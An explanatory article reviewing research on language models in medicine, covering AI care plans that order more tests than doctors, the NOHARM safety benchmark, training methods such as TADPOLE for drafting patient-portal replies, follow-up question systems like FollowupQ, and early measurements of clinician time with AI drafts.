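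The most common additions were five routine blood tests: a blood count, a metabolic panel, and checks for diabetes, thyroid problems and high cholesterol. Medicare pays less than $20 for each, so all five would cost less than $100. But if a model's orders cost the same as the doctors' in the 67 visits where the doctor ordered something, its extra $105 per visit would come to $158 for each visit where the doctor ordered nothing. More expensive tests, probably scans, must account for the rest.

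Cheap tests can still do harm. Laboratories usually set a normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it, and a comprehensive metabolic panel has 14 measurements. If these were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) of at least one abnormal result. The real chance is lower because some of the measurements rise and fall together, but a panel ordered for no particular reason could still lead to a second test, and sometimes to a diagnosis the patient would have been better off without.

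Some of the additional care was justified. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included orders that clinical guidelines support and the physician had left out. Those plans could also contain several pointless tests, and the other plans weren't necessarily wasteful, since guidelines don't cover every sensible order.

The researchers also told the models to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money. The plans became cheaper but still cost more than the doctors'. A hospital therefore can't rely on a one-line instruction to remove the excess, and some of the savings might come from omitting orders that patients needed.

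### Why a doctor orders nothing

A doctor's note records findings and decisions but seldom lists the tests the doctor considered and rejected, so "no tests ordered" is hard to interpret. Suppose a woman sees her doctor about tiredness, the note contains no blood test, and the AI recommends some. In the price comparison, the AI's tests count as excess in all three of these cases. If she had normal results from another clinic last month, the tests are a waste. If the doctor ordered tests through the record system without typing them into the note, the physicians' $97 is too low. If the doctor forgot, the AI has caught a mistake.

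The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection, so some models may have been trained on them, along with the doctors' plans. That would probably have made the AI plans more like the doctors', in which case the real gap is larger than the study found.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what notes leave out, from two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers there drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinics then saw and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. Academic physicians, also without knowing this, assessed the plans for some of the cases using only the notes.

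The academics preferred the AI-assisted plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Abaluck and colleagues also had laboratory results for common conditions, which most studies of this kind lack. With the AI's advice, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative but more negative tests for urinary infections and anemia, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. Clinics in Nigeria differ from American primary care, but the disagreement between the two groups of physicians is a reason for caution wherever experts judge AI advice on paper, because a thorough plan may look better to someone who hasn't met the patient.

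### The comparison with defensive medicine

Aran and colleagues write that AI-recommended care "parallels human defensive medicine", the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Aran warned of "defensive medicine at scale" if clinics followed such advice widely.

Models may recommend too much care, as doctors do, but the causes seem to differ. A doctor may order a needless scan for fear of being blamed for a missed tumor, but a model can't be sued. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, suggest that developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless without asking them to weigh clinical trade-offs. The Dartmouth team offers a similar explanation, and neither has been tested.

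AI drafts could, however, encourage ordinary defensive medicine. If a draft proposes a blood test and a clinician deletes it, the software may keep a record of the suggestion. A clinician who worries about lawsuits might then decide that ordering the test is safer than explaining later why she didn't. This is speculation, but worth checking in any clinic that stores unused drafts.

Medical evidence also can't settle how much weight AI should give to cost. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that there is rarely one right decision in medicine. In Owens and Bettelheim (2026), *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, he warns that AI that does everything possible for each patient would push the health system toward bankruptcy, while AI that saves money by default would provoke talk of "death panels". He wants the tools to offer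 clinicians several recommendations with the trade-offs of each. That might suit a doctor planning treatment, but it would make a draft reply to a patient even longer.

### NOHARM and the cost of leaving things out

A $314 plan isn't overtreatment if the patient benefits enough, so testing whether AI recommends too much care requires judging each recommendation by its likely benefit and harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care physician had written to a specialist at Stanford for advice, ten from each of ten specialties. They compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test, starting an antibiotic or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians, most of them specialists, independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings. They judged whether the expected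 benefit outweighed the expected harm, and how badly a patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or left out a right one.

The researchers then compared the recommendations of 31 models with these ratings, using three main measures.

| Measure | How it works | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Adds up harmful errors in each case, weighted by severity. One severe error is enough for a score of zero. | 46.1% to 69.5% |
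| Completeness | The share of cases in which the model recommended every highly appropriate action. | 28.2% to 67.1% |
| Restraint | Appropriate recommendations as a share of those rated appropriate or uncertain. | 44.6% to 69.3% |

For example, if a model recommends ten actions, of which six are appropriate, three uncertain and one harmful, its restraint is 6 out of 9, or 67%. The harmful action is excluded because it counts against safety instead. If the patient needed four highly appropriate actions and the model recommended only three of them, the case counts as incomplete, however good the rest of the advice was.

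The models made between about 12 and 40 severely harmful errors in the 100 cases, and 76.6% of these were omissions, such as a failure to order a critical test. This is weaker evidence against excessive care than it seems, because part of the figure reflects the test itself. A program that picked actions at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. Omissions made up only 50.2% of harmful errors of all severities, so slightly more than half of the mild and moderate errors must have been recommendations that the models shouldn't have made.

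Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that offered every patient only reassurance. It made a severe error in about 29% of cases. All the models were safer by this measure, with rates from 9% to 22%. But the weakest models made more severe errors in total, about 40 compared with the adviser's 29.

#### Restraint in models and doctors

Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases, ten each, with access to the internet but not to AI. The average model scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the physicians on completeness, and the best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference in restraint.

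Still, between 31% and 55% of the models' recommendations, excluding the harmful ones, were of uncertain value, a category that the researchers note includes many wasteful actions. The doctors were about as likely to recommend such actions. With only ten doctors and 30 cases, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the doctors and the models.

The setting probably explains some of the contrast with the cost study. Aran and colleagues compared the AI plans with notes from ordinary visits, while the physicians in NOHARM knew they were solving test cases and may well have written fuller plans than they would in a busy clinic. The same doctor could therefore look much more economical than a model in the cost study but no different from it in NOHARM.

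#### The best amount of restraint

Across 176 models and combinations of models, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. A model that recommends very freely is more likely to include something harmful, while a very selective one tends to miss something the patient needs. Models with more restraint usually gave less complete recommendations (a correlation of −0.69).

The researchers also had two of the models make recommendations more freely. This made GPT-5, which had been quite selective, safer, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already recommending a lot, less safe. An instruction to recommend less care could likewise make one model safer and another less safe, so a hospital would need to track the care its model leaves out as well as the care it recommends.

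The cases limit how far these results apply. In each one, a doctor had been puzzled enough to ask a specialist, and the researchers selected cases with sufficient clinical significance. Doing nothing would seldom be the best answer in such cases. Wu and colleagues say their results may not apply to straightforward primary care visits, where unnecessary tests are most likely to be a problem. They also told the raters to ignore cost.

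### When models hold back

An Israeli study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* gives a much lower estimate of excess care. Six commercial models recommended unnecessary tests in only 5.4% of cases (Blizovsky 2026, *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests*, in Hebrew). Their mistakes were concentrated on questions that doctors also disagree about. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, said that knowing "when to hold back" is among the hardest parts of practicing medicine (Swan 2026, *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*).

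The 5.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the 45% to 79% in the cost study unless the tasks were very different, as Swan's headline suggests they were. Asking a model whether a particular test is necessary strongly hints that the answer may be no, but a request for a whole care plan contains no such hint, so the model has to leave out unnecessary care unprompted. Models may correctly identify a test as unnecessary when asked about it and still include it in a plan, much as the Dartmouth models could write a good question but seldom did.

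Other evidence suggests that models become more selective when the task gives them a reason to. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026), seven models took a survey that 137 American physicians had answered in 2017. It asked which of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, they would discuss with two imaginary patients. In a 40-minute visit, the models' typical number was 11.5 services for one patient and 9 for the other. With only five minutes for prevention, it was 4 for both. Models and physicians ranked the services similarly, and both cut back when time was short, though not always on the same services. Where physicians were divided over whether to give advice on diet, exercise or weight, 38% of them favored it, compared with 8.8% of the models' responses.

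Adding up the price of tests as an AI orders them may have a similar effect. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), researchers had AI systems request tests step by step, matched each request to a standard billing code and totaled the prices, partly to discourage indiscriminate scans and biopsies. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents the optimistic view that models already outperform doctors at choosing tests with cost in mind, and cites an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" that was more accurate at lower cost.

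Training can also make testing more productive. *MedAction* (2026) compared three models on 100 hard diagnostic cases. One model, which the researchers had trained to request information over several turns, reached the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, with tests worth about $1,011 per case. Before that training, the same model was right in 46% of cases, with $841 of tests per case. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 62%, with about $1,162 of tests per case.

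An AI that orders more scans than clinicians can also choose them more accurately. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the notes of 100 patients admitted to a Boston hospital. Claude ordered 1.83 scans per patient and the clinicians ordered 1.41, but Claude's choices scored higher for accuracy (58% against 39%). The researchers had tuned Claude's instructions for this task, so a chatbot without that tuning might do worse.

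### Too much care and missed care together

A system can recommend too much care and still omit the care a patient most needs. Suppose a man writes to his clinic that his back pain is worse and he has started having trouble passing urine. A reply that suggests blood tests, a stronger painkiller and physiotherapy recommends plenty of care but leaves out the urgent step of going to the emergency department that day, which he needs to do because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine.

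The pattern also appears in real cases. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared models' advice with that of a hospital's team of cancer specialists. The small model gpt-oss-20b suggested an advanced scan for several patients and kept widening the search for a diagnosis when some of them needed a decision instead. It never recommended palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms when a cure is unlikely.

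Gourabathina and colleagues used the material closest to patient messages. Two of their four sets of cases contained text in a patient's voice, one from the Reddit forum used in the 2023 ChatGPT study and the other from messages to cancer clinics. Ten physicians and five models made three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The study treated the majority view of three physicians as the correct answer.

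Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. This comparison somewhat favors the physicians, because their own votes helped decide which answers were correct. Even so, GPT-4o agreed with the majority in 91.7% of decisions, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Under several conditions, DeepSeek-R1-32B had high rates of both unnecessary and harmful recommendations.

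The researchers then rewrote the patients' messages by adding words such as "really" or "maybe", or by changing or removing the patient's gender. Where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8. All five models are old, and a better one may be less affected by wording. But patients' messages vary far more in tone than these rewrites did, so a worried patient and a stoical one with the same problem could get different drafts.

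The cost comparison is probably a better guide than NOHARM to how often a draft will propose unnecessary care. Doctors in the cost comparison ordered no tests in two-thirds of visits, and Dartmouth clinicians left tests and treatment out of nearly three-quarters of the replies they sent. In both settings, the models proposed care even though there was usually nothing to order. NOHARM used cases difficult enough to send to a specialist, and few portal messages are that difficult.

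NOHARM is more useful for deciding what a clinician should look for when editing. She can see an unnecessary blood test in the draft and delete it in a few seconds, but if the draft omits a needed warning, she has to think of it herself.

Clinicians who write short replies can miss things too. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, evaluators scored local doctors' brief answers at 4.02 out of 5 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including what was important. All the models scored higher overall. Even if a hurried clinician deletes most of an AI draft, it might therefore remind her of something useful.

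However, NOHARM doesn't test whether a model asks the patient enough questions, because its models were advising a doctor who had already talked to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest safety score of NOHARM's 31 models, but it probably seldom asked about symptoms in its Dartmouth drafts.

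## Changing what the drafts contain

A hospital can change what a model drafts by rewriting the model's instructions, showing it examples or training it further. Seegmiller and colleagues tried four such changes on the three local models. The table shows how many replies contained each theme, averaged over the three test sets.

| Theme | Clinicians | Unadapted | Theme list | Similar replies | Fine-tuned | TADPOLE |
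|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 95% | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Symptom questions | 36% | 2% | 26% | 1% | 2% | 29% |
| Medication questions | 30% | 5% | 13% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 79% | 23% | 28% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 79% | 65% | 26% | 31% |
| Logistics | 56% | 59% | 64% | 56% | 38% | 36% |
| Care coordination | 45% | 78% | 82% | 69% | 69% | 83% |
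| Contingency planning | 22% | 18% | 18% | 11% | 2% | 25% |

### A list of themes in the prompt

The simplest change was to give the model a longer instruction. It said that good replies are "typically concise" and may contain some of the eight themes, and it explained each theme in a line.

Questions about symptoms then appeared in 26% of the local models' drafts, but the drafts contained even more explanation than before and proposed treatment almost as often. The models seem to have used the list as a set of things to include, not as options to choose from. The drafts also grew, despite the word "concise". Dividing recall by precision gives about five draft sentences for each sentence the nurses wrote, up from fewer than four.

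The frontier models also asked more questions. On the synthetic messages, the theme-level score for symptom questions rose from 0.49 to 0.87 for Claude, from 0.42 to 0.80 for GPT-OSS and from 0.16 to 0.71 for Gemini. The local models' average rose from 0.17 to 0.72. For comparison, another clinician scored 0.80. To reach 0.87, Claude must have asked about symptoms in at least 61% of its drafts. A few lines of instruction can therefore eliminate much of the shortage of symptom questions on messages like these, although medication questions improved less.

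These scores don't measure whether the questions were good, since a theme matches whenever both replies ask something about symptoms. Claude's content score fell slightly with the list, which suggests that many of its new questions differed from the physician's. The scores for medical assessment stayed at exactly 0.50, so the frontier models probably still explained something in nearly every draft, though the list does name assessment as part of a good reply. The researchers didn't test an instruction to ask first and explain later, which might have worked better.

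A small study from another specialty also suggests that the set-up matters. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from radiation oncology patients. They preferred the replies from two systems the institution managed itself to Epic's drafts, and thought those replies would need less editing. The systems may have differed in more than their instructions, so the result doesn't show which part of the set-up helped.

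### Five similar past messages

The next version used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the prompt. For each new message, the program searched the 144,000 training pairs for the five whose message and chart summary were most similar. It added these five to the prompt, along with the replies clinicians had sent, and the model then generated a new reply.

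This reduced assessment to 79% and planning to 65%, but it didn't produce more questions. The examples probably contained very few. If 5% of sent replies include a symptom question, as in the sent-reply set, the chance that at least one of five examples does is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5).

The search also compared the message and the chart together, so it could easily have returned patients with similar medical histories who were writing about something else.

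The three local models used the examples very differently. On the nurse-written set, their recall averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the average is a poor predictor of any one model's recall.

### Fine-tuning on real replies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Seegmiller and colleagues trained each local model to produce the clinician's reply from a message and its chart summary, using all 144,000 training messages. Their method needs little computation because it trains only a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took one pass through the data on a single graphics processor.

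Assessment fell to 23% and planning to 26%, so the excess of both nearly disappeared. The drafts also became about as long as clinicians' replies. On the nurse-written set, precision rose from 0.07 to 0.15 but recall fell from 0.26 to 0.16, so a clinician would have much less text to delete but would also find less worth keeping.

If reading takes no effort, editing a fine-tuned draft takes less effort than writing from scratch when a deletion takes less than about 18% of the effort of an addition. For an unadapted draft, the threshold is 8%. But fine-tuning also lowers recall, so even if deletions took no effort, editing would save at most 16% of the writing, down from 26%.

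Fine-tuning left symptom questions in 2% of drafts. That figure may be too low, because it conflicts with another result in the paper. The fine-tuned models scored 0.38 for symptom questions on the synthetic messages, which is possible only if at least 18% of those drafts, and so at least 6% of drafts on average, contained such questions. At either rate, the drafts contained symptom questions far less often than replies from clinicians who had time to think. The models were fine-tuned on replies written on ordinary working days, and those replies seldom contain questions.

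### TADPOLE

The researchers wanted the drafts to ask more questions without returning to long explanations. For this they needed training examples that paired a better reply with a worse one, which they produced automatically.

1. A fine-tuned model writes replies to 8,000 messages from the training data.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, receives each reply and one theme. There are 1,000 replies for each of the eight themes.
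3. The larger model writes one version of the reply with more content on that theme, and another with such content removed.
4. The version with more becomes the preferred reply and the version with less becomes the rejected one.
5. The fine-tuned model trains on the 8,000 pairs.

Suppose the reply is "Sorry to hear about your back. We'll call you tomorrow", and the theme is symptom questions. The larger model might add "When did the pain start?" to make the preferred version. The reply has no question to remove, so the rejected version could be almost the same as the original. Fine-tuned models rarely ask questions, so most of what they learn about asking from TADPOLE must come from the additions.

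TADPOLE's design resembles an earlier method for training models to ask better questions, but it changes whether a theme is present rather than grading the quality of its content. For every theme, including assessment and planning, the preferred reply is the one with more of it. Clinicians helped choose the themes but don't compare the two replies, so the training reflects their preferences only indirectly.

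#### The loss function

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. An older approach first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to score well on those predictions. DPO skips the separate model and adjusts the language model directly, by making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

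$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a_i) - g(b_i)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}{p_0(y \mid x_i)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning in TADPOLE |
|---|---|
| $N$ | The number of pairs, 8,000; the loss is an average over all of them |
| $x_i$ | What the model reads for pair $i$: the instruction, message and chart summary |
| $a_i$ and $b_i$ | The preferred and the rejected reply in pair $i$ |
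| $\theta$ | The numbers that training adjusts |
| $p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$ | The probability that the model in training would write reply $y$ after reading $x_i$ |
| $p_0(y \mid x_i)$ | The same probability for a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model |
| $g(y)$ | The change in the probability of reply $y$, on a logarithmic scale |
| $\beta$ | How strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy; here 0.01 |
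| $\sigma$ | The logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

The fraction in $g$ shows how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The loss falls when this fraction increases more for the preferred reply than for the rejected one. The two replies share most of their sentences, so the model learns mainly from the content that differs.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical. The fraction is 1 for both replies, its logarithm is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes each word of a 60-word preferred reply 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes nearly 20 times more likely, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the rejected reply also becomes about 20 times less likely, the number inside σ is roughly 0.01 × (3 + 3) = 0.06, and the loss drops only to 0.66. With a β of 0.1, it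 would drop to 0.44. A small β therefore lets the model move far from where it started before the loss levels off.

Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each adjustment. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model's text to degenerate.

#### What TADPOLE changed

TADPOLE raised symptom questions to 29% and medication questions to 20%, while assessment stayed low at 28%. No other version both increased these questions and kept assessment low. TADPOLE also restored contingency planning, which fine-tuning had almost eliminated.

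The models learned, to some extent, when to include questions about symptoms. A model that included them in every draft would score 0.37 on the nurse-written set and 0.10 on the sent-reply set. TADPOLE's models scored 0.45 and 0.18, so their questions appeared disproportionately in replies to messages where clinicians also asked about symptoms. The list of themes also scored 0.45 on the nurse-written set, without any training.

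The result for medical assessment is less convincing. The overall share of TADPOLE's drafts that contain an assessment is close to the clinicians' 34%, but its score on the nurse-written set was only 0.30. A model that put an assessment in a random 28% of drafts would score about 0.29. TADPOLE may therefore have included about the right number of assessments, but largely in replies to the wrong messages.

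TADPOLE's drafts also contained too many promises of follow-up. Care coordination, such as telling the patient that someone will call, appeared in 83% of drafts, compared with 45% of clinicians' replies. A clinician who sends such a promise has to make sure somebody calls. If she overlooks the promise in the draft, the patient may wait for a call that no one has arranged.

### Small gains and a large percentage

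The content-level edit-F1 scores, which measure how far a draft's details overlap with the clinician's reply, changed much less than the themes did.

| Version of the local models | Sent-reply set | Nurse-written set | Synthetic-message set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Theme list | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Similar replies | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
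| Fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

TADPOLE raised the score by 0.04 on each set, but it didn't beat plain fine-tuning on either set of real messages. On the sent-reply set, it was behind by 0.01 in content, which could easily be chance, and further behind in themes (0.59 against 0.62). Seegmiller and colleagues suspect that their themes are less suited to replies written in a hurry. That would make sense, since a draft is marked down for including a question that the clinician had no time to ask.

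The researchers tried four kinds of preference pair and chose the one that did best on the nurse-written set. Because this was also a test set, the choice slightly inflates TADPOLE's results. When the preferred reply had added content and the rejected one was the original, the content score fell to 0.10, lower than before the extra training. The widely quoted Qwen3 score of 0.25 comes from another kind of pair, in which the original was preferred to a version with content removed. That score was the best among twelve combinations of model and pair type, so 0.20 is a fairer estimate of what TADPOLE achieves on the synthetic messages.

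A model with 8 billion parameters that comes close to Gemini's performance could still be useful to a hospital, because the hospital can run it on its own server without sending patients' messages elsewhere.

#### What the 33% means

Seegmiller and colleagues report that theme-driven adaptation improved drafting "by 33% over 0-shot models", meaning the unadapted ones. They don't show the calculation, but the figure almost certainly comes from the average content score, which rose by one-third, from 0.12 to 0.16. The absolute gain is four points on a scale of 100.

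Plain fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Its average before rounding is 0.157, which is 31% better. Retrieving similar replies gave a 25% improvement without any training. The list of themes, the only other theme-driven method, made the local models' average slightly worse.

A draft gets a higher Edit-F1 score for matching the clinician's reply, even if that means repeating a mistake or leaving out correct advice. The score doesn't measure whether medical statements are true, although Dartmouth's press release describes the 33% as an improvement in "accuracy".

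In the same press release, Burdick says the better drafts "could save a busy clinician an hour or two of work a day", a claim Today's Hospitalist repeated. This is Burdick's hope, as the study did not measure how long anyone's work took.

None of the four versions distinguished between clinicians, and TADPOLE was trained on everyone's pooled replies. Seegmiller and colleagues call for adapting drafts to individual clinicians. A hospital could try this cheaply by retrieving only the clinician's own past replies. But new staff would have few past replies, and a model that closely imitated one clinician would also copy that clinician's bad habits.

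### Teaching a model to ask well

Some evidence suggests that ordinary preference training discourages models from asking questions, which is consistent with the Dartmouth team's explanation for its results. *STaR-GATE* (2024), a paper on teaching models to ask for clarification, cites research in which such training was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) judged which reply was better by how the conversation turned out. Simulated users answered the model's question, and the researchers checked whether the conversation led to the answer each user wanted. When a direct answer did equally well, the researchers preferred it, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly. TADPOLE has no such rule. A similar rule would suit patient messages, where an unnecessary question can delay the patient by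 a day, but it is harder to check that a medical reply was right.

*Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions* (Li, Mun and colleagues, 2025) presents ALFA, a method for improving the questions LLMs ask. TADPOLE's pairs are based on it. ALFA breaks a good question into six qualities: clarity, focus, whether the patient can answer it, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and wording that doesn't steer towards one diagnosis.

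The researchers collected questions from the same Reddit forum as the 2023 ChatGPT study. A large model rewrote each question to be better or worse in one quality at a time, and another check removed the 13.9% of pairs in which the change hadn't worked. Seegmiller and colleagues describe no such check for TADPOLE.

Li and colleagues then let the trained models question a simulated patient before answering each of 302 multiple-choice questions. The larger of their two models improved from 72.5% to 88.1% accuracy, making 56.6% fewer errors. Fine-tuning on the forum's human-written questions accounted for about four-fifths of that gain, bringing accuracy to 85.1%. For the smaller model, fine-tuning accounted for less than two-fifths of the gain and the graded pairs for the rest.

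Neutral wording mattered most of the six qualities. When the researchers left it out of the smaller model's training, accuracy dropped from 87.8% to 81.8%. This is relevant to the Dartmouth drafts because a draft that assumes reflux can include plenty of questions about reflux but none that would reveal that the patient is pregnant.

ALFA trains a model to write better questions, but someone drafting a reply also has to decide whether to ask one. The test was artificial because the simulated patient had only the information that people on the forum had found out, so it couldn't answer a good question that nobody had asked.

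### Asking before the message reaches the clinic

If a reply contains a question, the patient still has to wait for another round of messages. The Dartmouth group has also tried to ask patients the questions while they are writing their messages.

Its 2025 paper on follow-up questions presents a system called FollowupQ, which Gatto and colleagues developed with clinicians over 12 months. The system gives a language model several separate tasks:

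- It picks out the relevant parts of the patient's history and medication list and asks about them.
- It lists the most harmless and the most dangerous explanations for the symptoms and writes questions to rule out each.
- It asks about unclear symptoms, their timing, and anything the patient has tried at home.

The system then combines the questions and can remove duplicates and keep only the most important. Gatto and colleagues tested it on 150 real messages to which a clinician had replied with questions. They measured how much of the information the clinician requested would also come from answers to the system's questions.

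| Method, using Llama 3 | Questions per message | Clinician's questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, any number of questions | 11 | 35% |
| Plain prompt asking for 40 questions | 30 | 40% |
| FollowupQ | 36 | 62% |
| FollowupQ without duplicates | 22 | 57% |
| FollowupQ, ten most important questions | 10 | 42% |

Very few sick people would answer 36 questions. With ten questions, the advantage over a plain prompt of about the same length shrinks to seven percentage points. Gatto and colleagues think it shrinks because clinicians differ in which questions they would choose, and suggest fitting the selection to each clinician.

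The paper's main claim is that FollowupQ could reduce clinicians' follow-up messages by 34%. FollowupQ's full list of questions covered everything the clinician had asked in 34% of cases, compared with 15% for a plain prompt asking for 40 questions. The estimate assumes that patients answer every question, and it applies only to messages that led a clinician to ask something in writing. In the sent-reply set, 5% of replies contained a symptom question, so a 34% reduction would amount to less than 2% of all replies. The real benefit could be larger, because clinicians also get missing information by phone.

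Most of the matches came from the questions meant to rule out dangerous explanations, so a model's tendency to suggest serious illnesses is useful if the model turns each one into a question without naming it. Mentioning a serious illness in a draft can alarm patients.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Knowledge to Care*, added a structured map of medical knowledge to guide the questions. They improved on earlier methods by 5% to 8% on tests that included the Dartmouth group's public messages. As with FollowupQ, the main measure doesn't penalize additional questions, so it can't show how many questions patients would tolerate.

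#### PortalPal

The questions are meant for PortalPal, which the Dartmouth group has been developing since a class project in 2021. According to Dartmouth's 2025 account, PortalPal would ask a patient for missing details as soon as the patient had drafted a message, then repeat the answers so the patient could correct them. It would also sort the clinic's inbox by urgency and flag less urgent messages that stayed unopened too long. A clinician would still see and deal with every message.

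In 2026 PortalPal was still a research project, and the published results cover its individual parts, not its use in a clinic. Preum told NEPM that teaching a model to ask good follow-up questions is "not an easy problem" and that the models probably don't yet do it as well as clinicians.

Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, already offers something similar. In April 2026, one of its primary care clinics introduced an optional assistant for patients sending medical questions. It runs on an OpenAI model supplied with Vanderbilt's triage rules. The assistant asks a few questions and drafts a fuller message, which the patient can edit or ignore. It gives no medical advice.

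The tool grew out of a 2024 study in which AI-written questions were as clear and concise as clinicians' questions and more useful. Gatto and colleagues point out that the study used only seven synthetic messages. Vanderbilt is now measuring whether patients get answers sooner, which would be better evidence, but it had not published any results when it announced the tool.

Asking patients questions first avoids some of the problems with drafts. The clinician gets more information without more text to correct, and the model doesn't have to explain or recommend anything. But some of the work moves to the patient, and people who are very ill or find typing difficult may give up.

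### Copying what clinicians leave out

Fine-tuning reduced the models' excessive explanation by making them imitate busy clinicians, who also leave out things that patients need. Only 3% of the replies in the sent-reply set told patients what to do if things got worse, and only 2% of the fine-tuned drafts did. Some of the clinicians' omissions were reasonable, because a nurse may have given the warning by phone or the message may have been about a refill. The model learns to omit the warning without learning when that is reasonable.

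Rafailov and colleagues describe a similar problem with computer code. A model should learn to recognize common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it shouldn't make them as often as programmers do. Training on every reply sent to patients treats careful and rushed answers as equally good examples.

Edit-F1 can hide the problem because it counts a sensible question that the clinician didn't ask as a sentence to delete. FollowupQ's measure ignores additional questions, since the clinician may have forgotten to ask them. A model could improve on either measure while getting worse on the other, so the better choice depends on whether a hospital cares more about reducing editing or about catching missing information.

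TADPOLE partly corrects for what clinicians leave out, because its themes came from interviews about good replies as well as from real replies. Its preferred replies can include questions that clinicians had no time to write. But it still starts from a model trained on replies written during the working day, and its list of themes doesn't specify which warning a particular patient needs.

Some newer methods rely less on what clinicians wrote. *PCQC* (2026) compares the question a model asked with others it could have asked, so the model also learns from "questions never asked". *ResidencyRL* (2026) lets a model practice whole consultations with simulated patients and find its own way of taking a history. In blinded comparisons, clinicians preferred the trained model 87.6% of the time, even though both versions ran in a system optimized for the untrained one.

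Both methods depend on the patient answering straight away. Someone who writes to a clinic in the evening may not answer a follow-up question until the next day, or at all, so a model trained this way could ask good questions and still leave out the warning the patient needs that night.

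## What happens when clinicians use AI drafts

The Dartmouth team had to estimate editing from finished texts, but hospitals that already use AI drafts can measure clinicians' work directly. Their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, and whether the clinician started from the draft or a blank reply. According to these logs, the drafts save little or no time, though clinicians often say the drafts help.

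### Time spent reading and writing

The earliest measurements come from two pilots of Epic's tool in the summer of 2023, when it ran on GPT-4. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, 2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, the clinicians started from the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 2024) analyzed 10,679 replies and compared 52 physicians who volunteered to try the drafts with 70 colleagues who had none.

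The Dutch study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues covered 919 replies in 14 specialties in the spring of 2024. Clinicians began 58% of the replies from a draft, but more than half of those replies kept less than a tenth of the draft's words, so clinicians made real use of a draft in only about a quarter of all replies. Some may have started from a draft by clicking the wrong button.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Reading | Writing | Total |
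|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Before and after drafts became available | 113 s, then 118 s | 147 s, then 150 s | 260 s, then 268 s |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Without and with access to drafts | 21.8% longer | 5.9% shorter | Not reported |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Blank replies and drafts kept at least in part | 34 s and 53 s | 88 s and 74 s | 157 s and 153 s |

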